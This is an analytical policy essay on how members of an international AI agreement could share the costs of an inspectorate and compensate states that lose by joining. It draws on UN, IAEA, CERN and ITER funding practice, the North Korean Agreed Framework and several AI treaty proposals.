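Most worldwide bodies divide their costs by national income. The UN General Assembly revises its scale every three years. The scale starts with each state's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and adjusts for debt. States with an income per head below the world average get a discount equal to 80% of the gap. For example, a country at half the average has a gap of 50%, so the UN counts only 60% of its income, and richer members make up the difference. Every state pays at least 0.001% of the budget, and the least developed countries pay no more than 0.01%.

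No UN member pays more than 22% of the budget, a ceiling that currently affects only the United States. The ceiling helps keep the largest payer in and makes the organisation slightly less dependent on it, but everyone else has to pay more. The effect is much larger when a big payer is missing. The United States doesn't belong to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. The UN shares of UNIDO's 173 members add up to only 62.5%, so UNIDO scales them up to reach 100%. China's would rise to about 32%, but UNIDO applies the 22% ceiling to China as well. Most other members' shares in 2026–2027 are therefore about 84% higher than at the UN, compared with 60% if there were no ceiling. An AI body without the United States would face the same choice between charging China about a third of the budget and charging more to countries with far less AI.

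The IAEA bases its members' shares on the UN scale but charges its largest payer 25%. It also splits its budget into an ordinary part, which includes technical work and administration, and a part for safeguards. All members pay their normal share of the ordinary part, but poorer states long paid a reduced share of safeguards because they had argued that inspections mainly served the security of richer countries. The agency calls these states "shielded" and has been phasing out their discount since 2006, over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years depending on the group.

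Only the group with the 25-year transition still has a discount on the IAEA's safeguards costs, and its members pay 88% of their normal share in 2026. A state in this group with a normal share of 0.1% pays about €152,000, a saving of €21,000. Of the agency's 180 members, 122 pay or used to pay a reduced share, 26 pay the normal rate, and 32 richer ones cover the shortfall. An AI agreement could do the same for countries with no frontier developer. They would pay their full share for a secretariat that serves them and less for inspections that take place mostly in the United States and China. The IAEA's members needed decades to remove a discount that had no end date, which suggests setting one at the start.

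### Paying for a shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also charges its members by national income, averaged over recent years. Germany, the largest payer, contributes about a fifth of the total. CERN's council can limit any one member's share or make an exception for special circumstances. CERN publishes its results for everyone, so it would be pointless to charge by use. For the same reason, charging by income would suit safety research that all developers may read. CERN also tries to spread its contracts among companies from its member states, a benefit that outsiders mostly don't get.

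The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost of ITER, the fusion reactor being built in southern France, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States bear about 9% each. The members contribute roughly nine-tenths of this as components instead of cash. They agreed on a value for each component when they shared out the work, and a member earns that much credit on delivery, whatever the component cost to make. If a member earns a credit of 10 for a part that costs 16 to make, it bears the extra 6 itself.

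The arrangement is politically attractive because governments can spend most of the money on their own industry. It also gives each member a reason to limit its own costs. But a component that arrives late or doesn't fit holds up the whole project, and the other members pay for the delay. In 2022 engineers found that sections of ITER's reactor vessel had not been made precisely enough to weld together, and the repairs halted assembly. The project's expected construction cost rose from about €5 billion in 2006 to roughly €20 billion a decade later, and in 2024 its managers added another €5 billion and postponed the start of research to 2034. Some of the overruns and delays came from building a machine unlike any built before. Contributions in kind also make the total cost hard to establish, because much of the spending is in seven separate sets of accounts.

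A joint AI laboratory could use contributions in kind quite easily, since AI chips are standard products and their manufacturers already supply many customers. Chip-making states could contribute hardware, and others could contribute electricity or buildings. The main difficulty would be valuing the contributions, because new chips lose value quickly. A member that delivered chips two years late at the originally agreed price would get credit for much more than they were worth on delivery.

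EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, discourages free riding more simply, by dividing computing time in proportion to what each side paid. The EU covered about half the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and controls half of its time, which it gives to researchers through open competitions. Finland paid about a quarter and the other countries in the project paid the rest, and they divide the remaining time in proportion to their contributions. Researchers from countries that paid nothing can still apply for part of the EU's half.

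The EU plans to fund its AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training advanced models, mostly with private money. In its July 2025 proposal, the European Commission offered up to 17% of the capital cost, on condition that the participating countries at least match it. EU governments adopted the legal basis in January 2026. For a site costing €4 billion, the EU would contribute up to €680 million and national governments the same or more, with investors paying most of the remaining €2.64 billion. The EU and national governments would get computing time in return. Members of an AI agreement could also use such computing time to compensate a net loser. Private funding limits the cost to taxpayers, but investors need paying customers to recover their money, so this arrangement would be much better suited to a laboratory that sells its services than to one set up mainly for safety research.

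### When the largest payer doesn't pay

A contribution key sets what each state owes but doesn't ensure that it pays. By the end of September 2026, members owed the UN $1.46 billion for its regular budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The United States owed $1.31 billion of this, or about 90%, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) shows. By then 141 of the 193 members had paid in full, but this made little difference to the total owed.

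Some of the American arrears arise because the US and UN financial years differ, and some because of US law. In 1994 Congress limited the American share of UN peacekeeping costs to 25%, but the UN now charges 26.15%. On the 2025–2026 budget of $5.4 billion, that difference adds about $62 million to the arrears for the year. By September, American peacekeeping arrears had reached $2.95 billion.

Other arrears are deliberate. *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that Washington has withheld about $153 million for policy reasons, including $10.6 million meant for the UN Human Rights Council, and that it disputes the UN's figure for the total debt. UN Press (2026) reports that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, complained that the member responsible had "the capacity to pay". The United States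 plainly does, so dividing costs by ability to pay doesn't solve this problem.

China also pays late. It had not paid in full by 18 August and transferred $641 million in September. A late payment can do as much damage as a missing one, because salaries are due every month. In the spring of 2026, the UN had only enough cash to last until mid-August.

Inspection bodies are in the same position. The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's budget, and the APLN column says that both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), put the unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague was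 missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because its largest payer had not paid in full for 2026, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

The State Department had identified two of these bodies as directly advancing American national security, according to *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026). An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable to funding pressure, because its two largest payers would also be the main states under inspection. Either could weaken the inspection of its own data centres by paying late, without openly breaking the agreement.

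### Remedies for arrears

The oldest remedy for unpaid dues is to take away the debtor's vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, quoted in CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The IAEA has a similar rule. The threat has some effect. In December 1999 the United States paid $100 million to avoid losing its vote, CBS News reported. A former UN official told Reuters in August 2026 that Washington would probably lose its vote in January unless it paid more than the planned $725 million. But states know the limit in advance, so they can stay just below it for years and keep their vote.

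Members have also tried charging the debtor less. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly cut the ceiling on a member's share from 25% to 22%, and agreed to review it at the end of 2003 in light of members' arrears, according to the summary of its *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2000). The American media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall. CBS News explained that, under a 1999 US law, $582 million in arrears could be released only if the American share of peacekeeping costs fell. The reduction brought in some of the old debt, but a quarter of a century later the US is in arrears again. It also showed that a large payer could get better terms by withholding money.

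In June 2026 the UN changed a rule that had made its cash shortage worse. The rule required it to credit unspent money back to members even if it had never received the money. Suppose the UN billed members for 100, received 80 and spent 80. The rule treated the missing 20 as unspent and deducted it from future bills, so if the next budget was also 100, the UN could bill members for only 80, although it had no spare cash. The General Assembly has now agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent funds only when it has the cash, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). In PassBlue's *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026), Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said this should save about $1.2 billion in cash over 12 months. The UN's controller compared the change to plugging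 some of the holes in a leaking boat, UN Press reported, because members can still pay late or not at all. An AI body should avoid the old rule from the start, but it would also need other protection.

The IAEA fills some of the gap with voluntary contributions. It needs them partly because large payers have pressed for decades to hold down its regular budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* again gives that budget no increase for inflation, despite rising demand for the agency's work. Voluntary money is better than none, but donors choose what it pays for. In an AI inspectorate, a donor might fund only inspections of its rival.

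Access to chips would be a stronger incentive for most countries. Belfield proposes that only states that comply with international safeguards should be allowed to import the most advanced AI chips. If unpaid dues counted as a breach, a country that relies on imported chips would be unlikely to risk its supply to save a few million dollars. The threat would work least well against the two largest payers, the United States and China, because American companies design the leading chips and China is developing its own.

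The members could protect the inspections against late or missing payments with a reserve that everyone pays into before inspections begin. On the UN scale, the United States and China would together owe 42% of the budget. If all the other members paid in January and these two paid in September, the inspection body would have received 58% of its annual budget by the end of August and spent 67%, so a reserve of 9% would cover the gap. Working for a full year without either country's payment would require a reserve of 42%, or $84 million on a budget of $200 million. With that larger reserve, neither country could stop the inspections that year just by withholding its money, though it could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

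## What could net losers from an AI agreement be given, and who would pay?

A reserve would keep inspectors paid, but it would not compensate a state that gives up income or strategic advantage by joining. Several researchers have proposed compensating such states, mostly with access to chips, AI services or markets instead of money. None of them is known to have estimated the total cost.

### What the proposals offer

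*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly by controlling exports of AI chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe describes benefit-sharing partly as compensation for the burden of regulation. The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute, and the benefits would go especially to members in the Global South. These members could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the safety rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe expects the scheme to need a large budget but leaves open how members would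 fund it.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, covers a wider range of options. According to its publisher, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one aim it discusses is to attract states to common safety standards by making access to AI conditional on adopting them. Other aims, such as economic development, are unrelated to compensation. The paper sets out options rather than a treaty, so governments would still have to decide who pays, who receives and how much.

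*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme whose main incentive is market access. A new International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, for meeting international standards. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. For example, they could refuse cars designed with such AI. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a certified state would also have to restrict its own trade in AI products with uncertified states.

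This scheme borrows from civil aviation and shipping, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. In a similar arrangement, American officials already assess how well foreign governments supervise their airlines. If a government fails the assessment, none of its airlines can add new flights to the United States.

The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that dozens of models already exceeded in 2025. Members could keep running existing AI systems on monitored chips and would normally get permission to buy more chips. Buying equipment to make chips would require the consent of every member of an Executive Council,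 initially the United States and China. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment, but they could rent monitored computing capacity in member states unless the members decided to stop that too.

A state could leave this draft treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If it later tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, the members could respond with sabotage or military force. The draft specifies who would fund the joint costs but not how much they would be, and it doesn't require any state to compensate another for lost income.

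| Proposal | Main benefit to members | Condition | Treatment of non-members | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and control exports | No access to frontier chips or high-risk models | States that gain most; amount left open |
| Dennis and colleagues | Development resources, model access or money | Could include common safety standards | For governments to decide | For governments to decide |
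| Trager and colleagues | Access to members' markets | Certified national regulation | Import bans on goods made with their AI | Mainly exporters that stay outside |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips and continued use of existing AI | No large training runs; inspections | Sales of chips and equipment normally refused | Council members fund joint costs; no amount |

These benefits would be most useful to states without frontier AI, which would usually lose the least from a compute limit. Chips or model access would be of little use to the United States, whose companies already supply both.

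### Five forms of compensation

*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides the options into development resources, access to advanced AI, and financial benefits. The table separates cash from a share of revenue and adds market access, which governments can also offer countries in return for joining.

| Form | Value to the recipient | Cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient break the agreement? |
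|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Full amount, usable for anything | Full amount, usually from taxes | Future payments only | Indirectly, by funding a secret project |
| Access to running models | High where people can use them; low without power, connections or local languages | Chips, electricity and lost sales | Within hours | Somewhat, if the models help with AI research or their output trains another model |
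| Chips | High if the state has electricity and engineers | Purchase price and some strategic advantage | Hardly, once delivered, though chips age within a few years | Yes, more than any other form |
| Share of AI revenue | Uncertain; grows with the industry | Rises and falls with revenue | Future payments only | Indirectly, like cash |
| Market access | High for exporters | Often small overall, but competing firms lose sales | Yes, though importers would object | Little, unless it covers chips or chip-making equipment |

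Of these, model access is probably the easiest to combine with a compute limit, because the supplier keeps the chips and can end the service if the recipient breaks the rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests offering monitored access to private frontier models as well as money. But relying on foreign models for hospitals or the tax office would give the supplier power over the recipient, and a state might accept less compensation in another form to avoid that.

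A share of AI companies' revenue would suit a loss that nobody can predict. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A simpler version could use revenue instead of profits. One percent of Anthropic's revenue would have been $12 million in the first half of 2025 and $163 million a year later. If the industry's growth also made a follower's sacrifice larger, the follower's compensation would rise too. But recipients would profit from faster AI growth, so they might later support loosening the limit.

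Sharing could also make a race less attractive. GovAI mentions this as a reason to share benefits, since states have less reason to take risks if losing a race would hurt them less. In Gan's model of a pause, full strategic control is worth 4, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, compared with 2.5 for a joint pause. If the winner had to give the loser 1 of the 4, the breakout would be worth only 0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4, slightly less than the joint pause, so neither country would want to break out. But a government that had just broken one agreement to gain control would have little reason to honour another that required it to share that control.

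### A leader compensates a follower

A freeze would keep the follower in second place, so the leader might have to pay the follower to agree. If the agreement is worth 5 more than a race to the leader and 2 less than a race to the follower, any payment between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. With a payment of 3, the leader gains 2 and the follower gains 1.

An American president could hardly ask Congress to send China billions of dollars, so compensation would more likely be lower tariffs or looser export controls. These could also cost the leader less than cash. If the leader gains 5 from the agreement and gives up only 1 to make a concession worth 3 to the follower, it keeps a gain of 4. The leader's exporters would even support the concession. However, many of the things China most wants are chips and the machines that make them, which would shorten the time it needs to catch up in secret.

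The follower would also have to lose the benefit if it cheated. In Gan's model, a promised payment of 0.3 can roughly double how long a pause works, but only on that condition. Tariff cuts meet the condition fairly well because the leader can reverse them, but the leader can't take back what the follower has learned from imported equipment.

### Followers compensate a leader

Under a fixed ceiling that only the leader has reached, the leader gives up more than anyone else. Suppose it would lose 12 by joining, while three other states would gain 6, 5 and 4, a total of 15. If each of the three pays 80% of its gain, they contribute 4.8, 4 and 3.2, which together cover the leader's loss of 12.

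The paying states could agree that their pledges become binding only if the total reaches 12, the amount the leader needs. No two of them gain enough to cover 12, so each knows that its refusal would end the agreement. If the leader needed only 8, any two could cover it, and each state would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. Free riding can therefore be worse when the payers' total gains exceed the required compensation by more.

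Payments from followers to the United States would have to be very large to match its losses. Suppose it asked for $100 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic alone may eventually owe for hardware in an average year. If the other UN members split this in proportion to their UN dues, China would pay about $26 billion, Japan $9 billion and Germany $7 billion. Germany could afford its share, which would be less than half of its net payment to the EU in 2024, but China would probably refuse to pay its main rival.

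Allies have paid the United States on this scale before, covering about $54 billion of the $61 billion it spent on the 1991 Gulf War. But that war had a clear purpose and ended within weeks, whereas compensation for a compute limit could continue for decades. The followers could more easily offer trade concessions or accept a limit that preserves some of the leader's advantage.

### Rich members compensate states without frontier AI

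Most of these states would lose little from a compute limit, so only some of what rich members give them would be compensation. Compared with staying out, a country that hosts data centres might lose $300 million a year in business and gain $100 million in safety, so it would need $200 million a year in compensation. A neighbour with no data centres might need no compensation but still ask for access to AI because the host gets something. A fund that provides both compensation and aid should keep separate accounts for them, or the neighbour's aid will look like compensation for the limit.

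Giving people access to AI can be cheaper than giving them cash. Suppose an AI company provides 5 million free subscriptions in a poor country. Each subscription normally sells for $20 a month and costs the company $5 a month to serve. One million of the users would have paid the full price, and the other 4 million value the service at $10 a month.

- The country gains $720 million a year: $240 million from users who no longer pay and $480 million from new users.
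- The company bears $480 million: $240 million in lost sales and $240 million in extra costs.
- At the normal price, the gift would appear to be worth $1.2 billion.

A cash grant of $480 million would cost the same as the gift but give the country a third less. The gift only has this advantage while the company has spare capacity. If chips are so scarce that the company has to turn away paying customers, the gift's true cost is what those customers would have paid.

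Rich governments would probably have to reimburse the company, and they should pay its cost rather than its list price. An American government would find this easier than sending cash abroad, because the money would go to an American firm. It would still want contributions from Japan and the EU members, which might object to subsidising American exports. A fund could meet this objection by buying from companies in several member states, including those that run cheaper open models.

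Recipients may get better terms if two groups of states compete for them. O'Keefe warns that the scheme may have to compete with Chinese offers of technology that carry fewer conditions, and notes that some in the Global South feel similar nuclear programmes have fallen short of their aims. China's promised AI training places are an early example of this competition. A state that can get help from China without accepting a compute limit would expect more from an agreement that includes one.

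### Should governments or firms receive the money?

Conditional payments work well when they go to a government, because the government decides whether to comply. If a treaty fund paid companies directly, a company that had obeyed every rule would lose the money if a ministry started a secret project.

Firms bear much of the loss and can persuade their governments not to sign. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends more public research funding, partly to compensate companies hurt by export controls and to convince allies to cooperate on them. For the Netherlands or Japan, help for a few makers of chipmaking equipment could matter more than a payment to the treasury.

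Domestic law may require some payments. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could take over chips for a public purpose if it paid the appropriate compensation required by the Constitution. Their draft reduces the need for this by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work. For smaller clusters, governments could buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility.

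An owner who keeps the chips but can no longer train large models would have a much weaker legal claim. Since the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* decision, American courts have weighed the size of the loss, the investor's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and owners usually lose. Governments sometimes pay anyway to end a dispute. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion over the early closure of their nuclear plants. The money covered electricity they could no longer produce and investments they had made after parliament briefly extended the plants' lives.

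A promise to cover all losses would encourage companies to keep building. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and would earn 12, or 7 if a limit takes effect, and there is a 50% chance of a limit. Average earnings are 9.5, so the company shouldn't build it. If the government promises to cover the loss of 5, the company earns 12 either way and builds. Taxpayers then pay 2.5 on average for a project that wasn't worth starting. An early cut-off date for compensation would prevent this for later investments, as it did for CFC factories under the Montreal Protocol.

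Researchers might need compensation too, because a state outside the agreement could hire them. An international centre began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994 to address the same risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, a small fraction of the investment in data centres.

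The most workable arrangement is probably for compensation under the treaty to go to governments, and for each government to decide what it owes its companies. If the US government compensates American firms from tax revenue, their consent is easier to get, but the country's total loss stays the same. Only money or benefits from other members can reduce that loss.

### Does compensation arm a rival?

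This objection is hard to answer when the compensation consists of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 12 days. The chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices. A gift that is small by the AI industry's standards could therefore give the recipient enough compute to break the agreement.

The chips could come with restrictions. Training needs fast connections between chips, at least with 2025 methods, while running an existing model can work with much slower ones. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that make large training runs impractical. The members could also keep the chips in a third country or fit them with remote off switches. These measures would not fully protect against a determined government, and slow cables would not stop it from using existing models for research. Scher and colleagues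 thought in 2025 that this danger was still small, but models have improved a lot since then.

O'Keefe similarly warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the shared chips or models. Model access and tariff cuts avoid most of this risk. Cash is riskier than it appears, because even if it pays for hospitals, it frees other money for a secret project. But the leader has to compare a compensated rival under inspection with an uncompensated rival in an open race. A payment that slightly increases the rival's means could still be worthwhile if it gives inspectors access they would otherwise lack.

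### Does it invite exaggerated losses and threats to leave?

States would exaggerate their losses, and a badly designed payment could increase the activity it was meant to reduce, as happened with HFC-23. For physical assets, a buy-out rule could help limit exaggeration. Suppose a company's chips were worth 10 before the limit. The company declares what they are worth afterwards and receives the difference, but the fund may buy the chips at the declared value.

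If the true value is 7, an honest company receives 3. A company that declares only 2 receives 8, but the fund can then buy the chips for the declared 2 and either resell them for 7 or put them to a permitted use worth 7. The fund spends 10, recovers 7 and still pays a net 3, so the company gains nothing by lying. This works only if the earlier value is known and somebody else can use the chips, so it can't be used to compensate for forgone income.

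Compensation might also encourage members to threaten to leave. After Britain won its EU rebate, four other states cited the same principle in their own claims. Members of an AI agreement could tie payments to a public measure that applies to everyone, and not raise them just because a state complains. A state with a genuine new loss would then have to wait for the next review, and might leave before it.

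The draft treaty's withdrawal terms address threats to leave more directly. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a country, and leaving is worth 12 if it keeps its chips but only 5 if it doesn't. If it has to surrender the chips before leaving, its threat to leave is no longer believable. The rule also makes joining riskier, so a cautious government might demand more compensation at the start. Enforcement is uncertain too. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that UN sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

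### Can a promise survive a change of government?

North Korea had earlier accepted compensation for freezing part of that programme, under the Agreed Framework it signed with the United States in October 1994. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for bombs and was building two larger ones. In return for giving up all three, it would receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until the first was ready.

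| Side | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Freeze its reactors and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring | The freeze held until December 2002 |
| North Korea | Dismantle them by the time the new reactors were complete | The process never got that far |
| North Korea | Stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and eventually accept full inspections | It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 |
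| United States | Arrange two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first reactor concrete in August 2002, and the project ended in 2006 |
| United States | Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Oil arrived, often late, until late 2002 |
| United States | Reduce trade barriers and move towards normal relations | It eased some sanctions in 1995 and more in 2000, but the two never opened embassies |

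The United States negotiated the deal, but its allies took on most of the cost. South Korea agreed to pay 70% of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan agreed to pay about $1 billion. The United States spent roughly $400 million, mostly on oil.

Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them opposed the deal. The Senate had not ratified the Framework as a treaty, and Congress had to approve money for the oil each year, which it often did late. George W. Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, was much more sceptical of the agreement than Bill Clinton's had been.

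In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Critics argue that North Korea took the oil while it cheated and would never have given up nuclear weapons. Defenders of the deal reply that the United States was years late with the reactors and did little to normalise relations. They add that the United States lost a working freeze on plutonium when it stopped the oil over a far less advanced uranium programme. There is good evidence that North Korea acquired enrichment technology before 2002, and it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. It is much less clear whether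 North Korea would have gone as far if the United States had delivered on time.

The agreement still kept the Yongbyon reactor from producing plutonium for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. But both sides had put off their most important steps until late in the process, so each could accuse the other of not intending to take them.

US rules on access to AI chips have already changed with a change of government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries including China and Russia got no chips, and a large middle group fell in between. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect. A state that had joined an agreement in return for guaranteed access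 to chips could have lost that access within four months.

Paying in installments would reduce the recipient's loss if the payer broke its promise. If a payer owes 12 at the end of a year, a new government could refuse to pay, and the recipient would lose all 12. With monthly payments of 1, the recipient would lose only the payments still due. But if inspectors discovered after six months that the recipient had cheated, it would already have collected 6. A deposit with a third party avoids this trade-off, provided a new government can't withdraw the money. Ratification by the US Senate would also help, although the United States left a ratified missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

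### Exclusion instead of payment

Members can also induce a state to join by making it worse off outside the agreement. Lowering its outside payoff by 3 affects its decision as much as paying it 3 to join, but the two methods differ in who bears the cost and when.

Members of an agreement must pay compensation for every state that joins in return for it, but threatening to cut off chips costs them only if some states stay out. Suppose ten states would each need a payment of 2 units to join. Paying all ten would cost the members 20. If the members instead threatened to cut off chips, each excluded state would lose 3, and the members would lose 1 in sales for each state they excluded. The threat would cost the members nothing if all ten joined, and 2 if two stayed out.

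One argument for relying on exclusion alone is that a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. A state without its own industry therefore has no other supplier, and Belfield considers access to these chips a key incentive to join. Exclusion also needs no money from parliaments and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate their losses. Unlike with ordinary trade sanctions, members would have their own reason to carry out the threat, because chips sold to an outsider could help it train a forbidden model.

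This would probably be enough for most small and medium-sized states, but it would be less reliable against China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into the country. Even 100,000 of these chips in a single cluster could reach the draft treaty's training limit in less than three hours. China is also building its own chip industry, and it already faces export controls, so a threat to keep them would take little away from it.

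The United States would be even harder to exclude, because its companies design the leading chips. It depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but neither government is likely to cut off its main military ally over a compute limit.

Exclusion also requires suppliers to cooperate. The Diplomat (2023) reported that Washington had lobbied its allies for months but did not get them to agree before the chip controls of October 2022. The Netherlands later accepted most controls on lithography machines but remained sceptical of broader ones. Suppliers may therefore need compensation themselves, as CSET suggests, before they will help exclude anyone else.

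A permanent club also creates resentment. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "strategy of control" for a policy that would keep cutting-edge AI among a small group of American allies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, argues that export controls and technology blockades make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI governance. Chinese institutions have an obvious interest in making that argument, but a government that feels cornered may well prefer to build its own chips.

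Many proposals combine exclusion with benefits because either may be too weak alone. Suppose a state gets 4 inside the agreement and 10 outside, and the other members will pay it at most 4 to join. With the full payment, it is still 2 better off outside. If exclusion lowers its outside payoff to 7 but the members pay nothing, it is still 3 better off outside. With both, a payment of 3 is enough. In O'Keefe's scheme, benefit-sharing compensates members for following the rules, and export controls stop outsiders from profiting by ignoring them.

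If the excluded state develops its own chips and its payoff from staying outside the agreement rises from 7 to 9, the payment it needs to join rises from 3 to 5, which is more than the others are willing to give. An offer to China might therefore cost least while China still depends on foreign technology. That is also when American politicians are most likely to think no offer is necessary.
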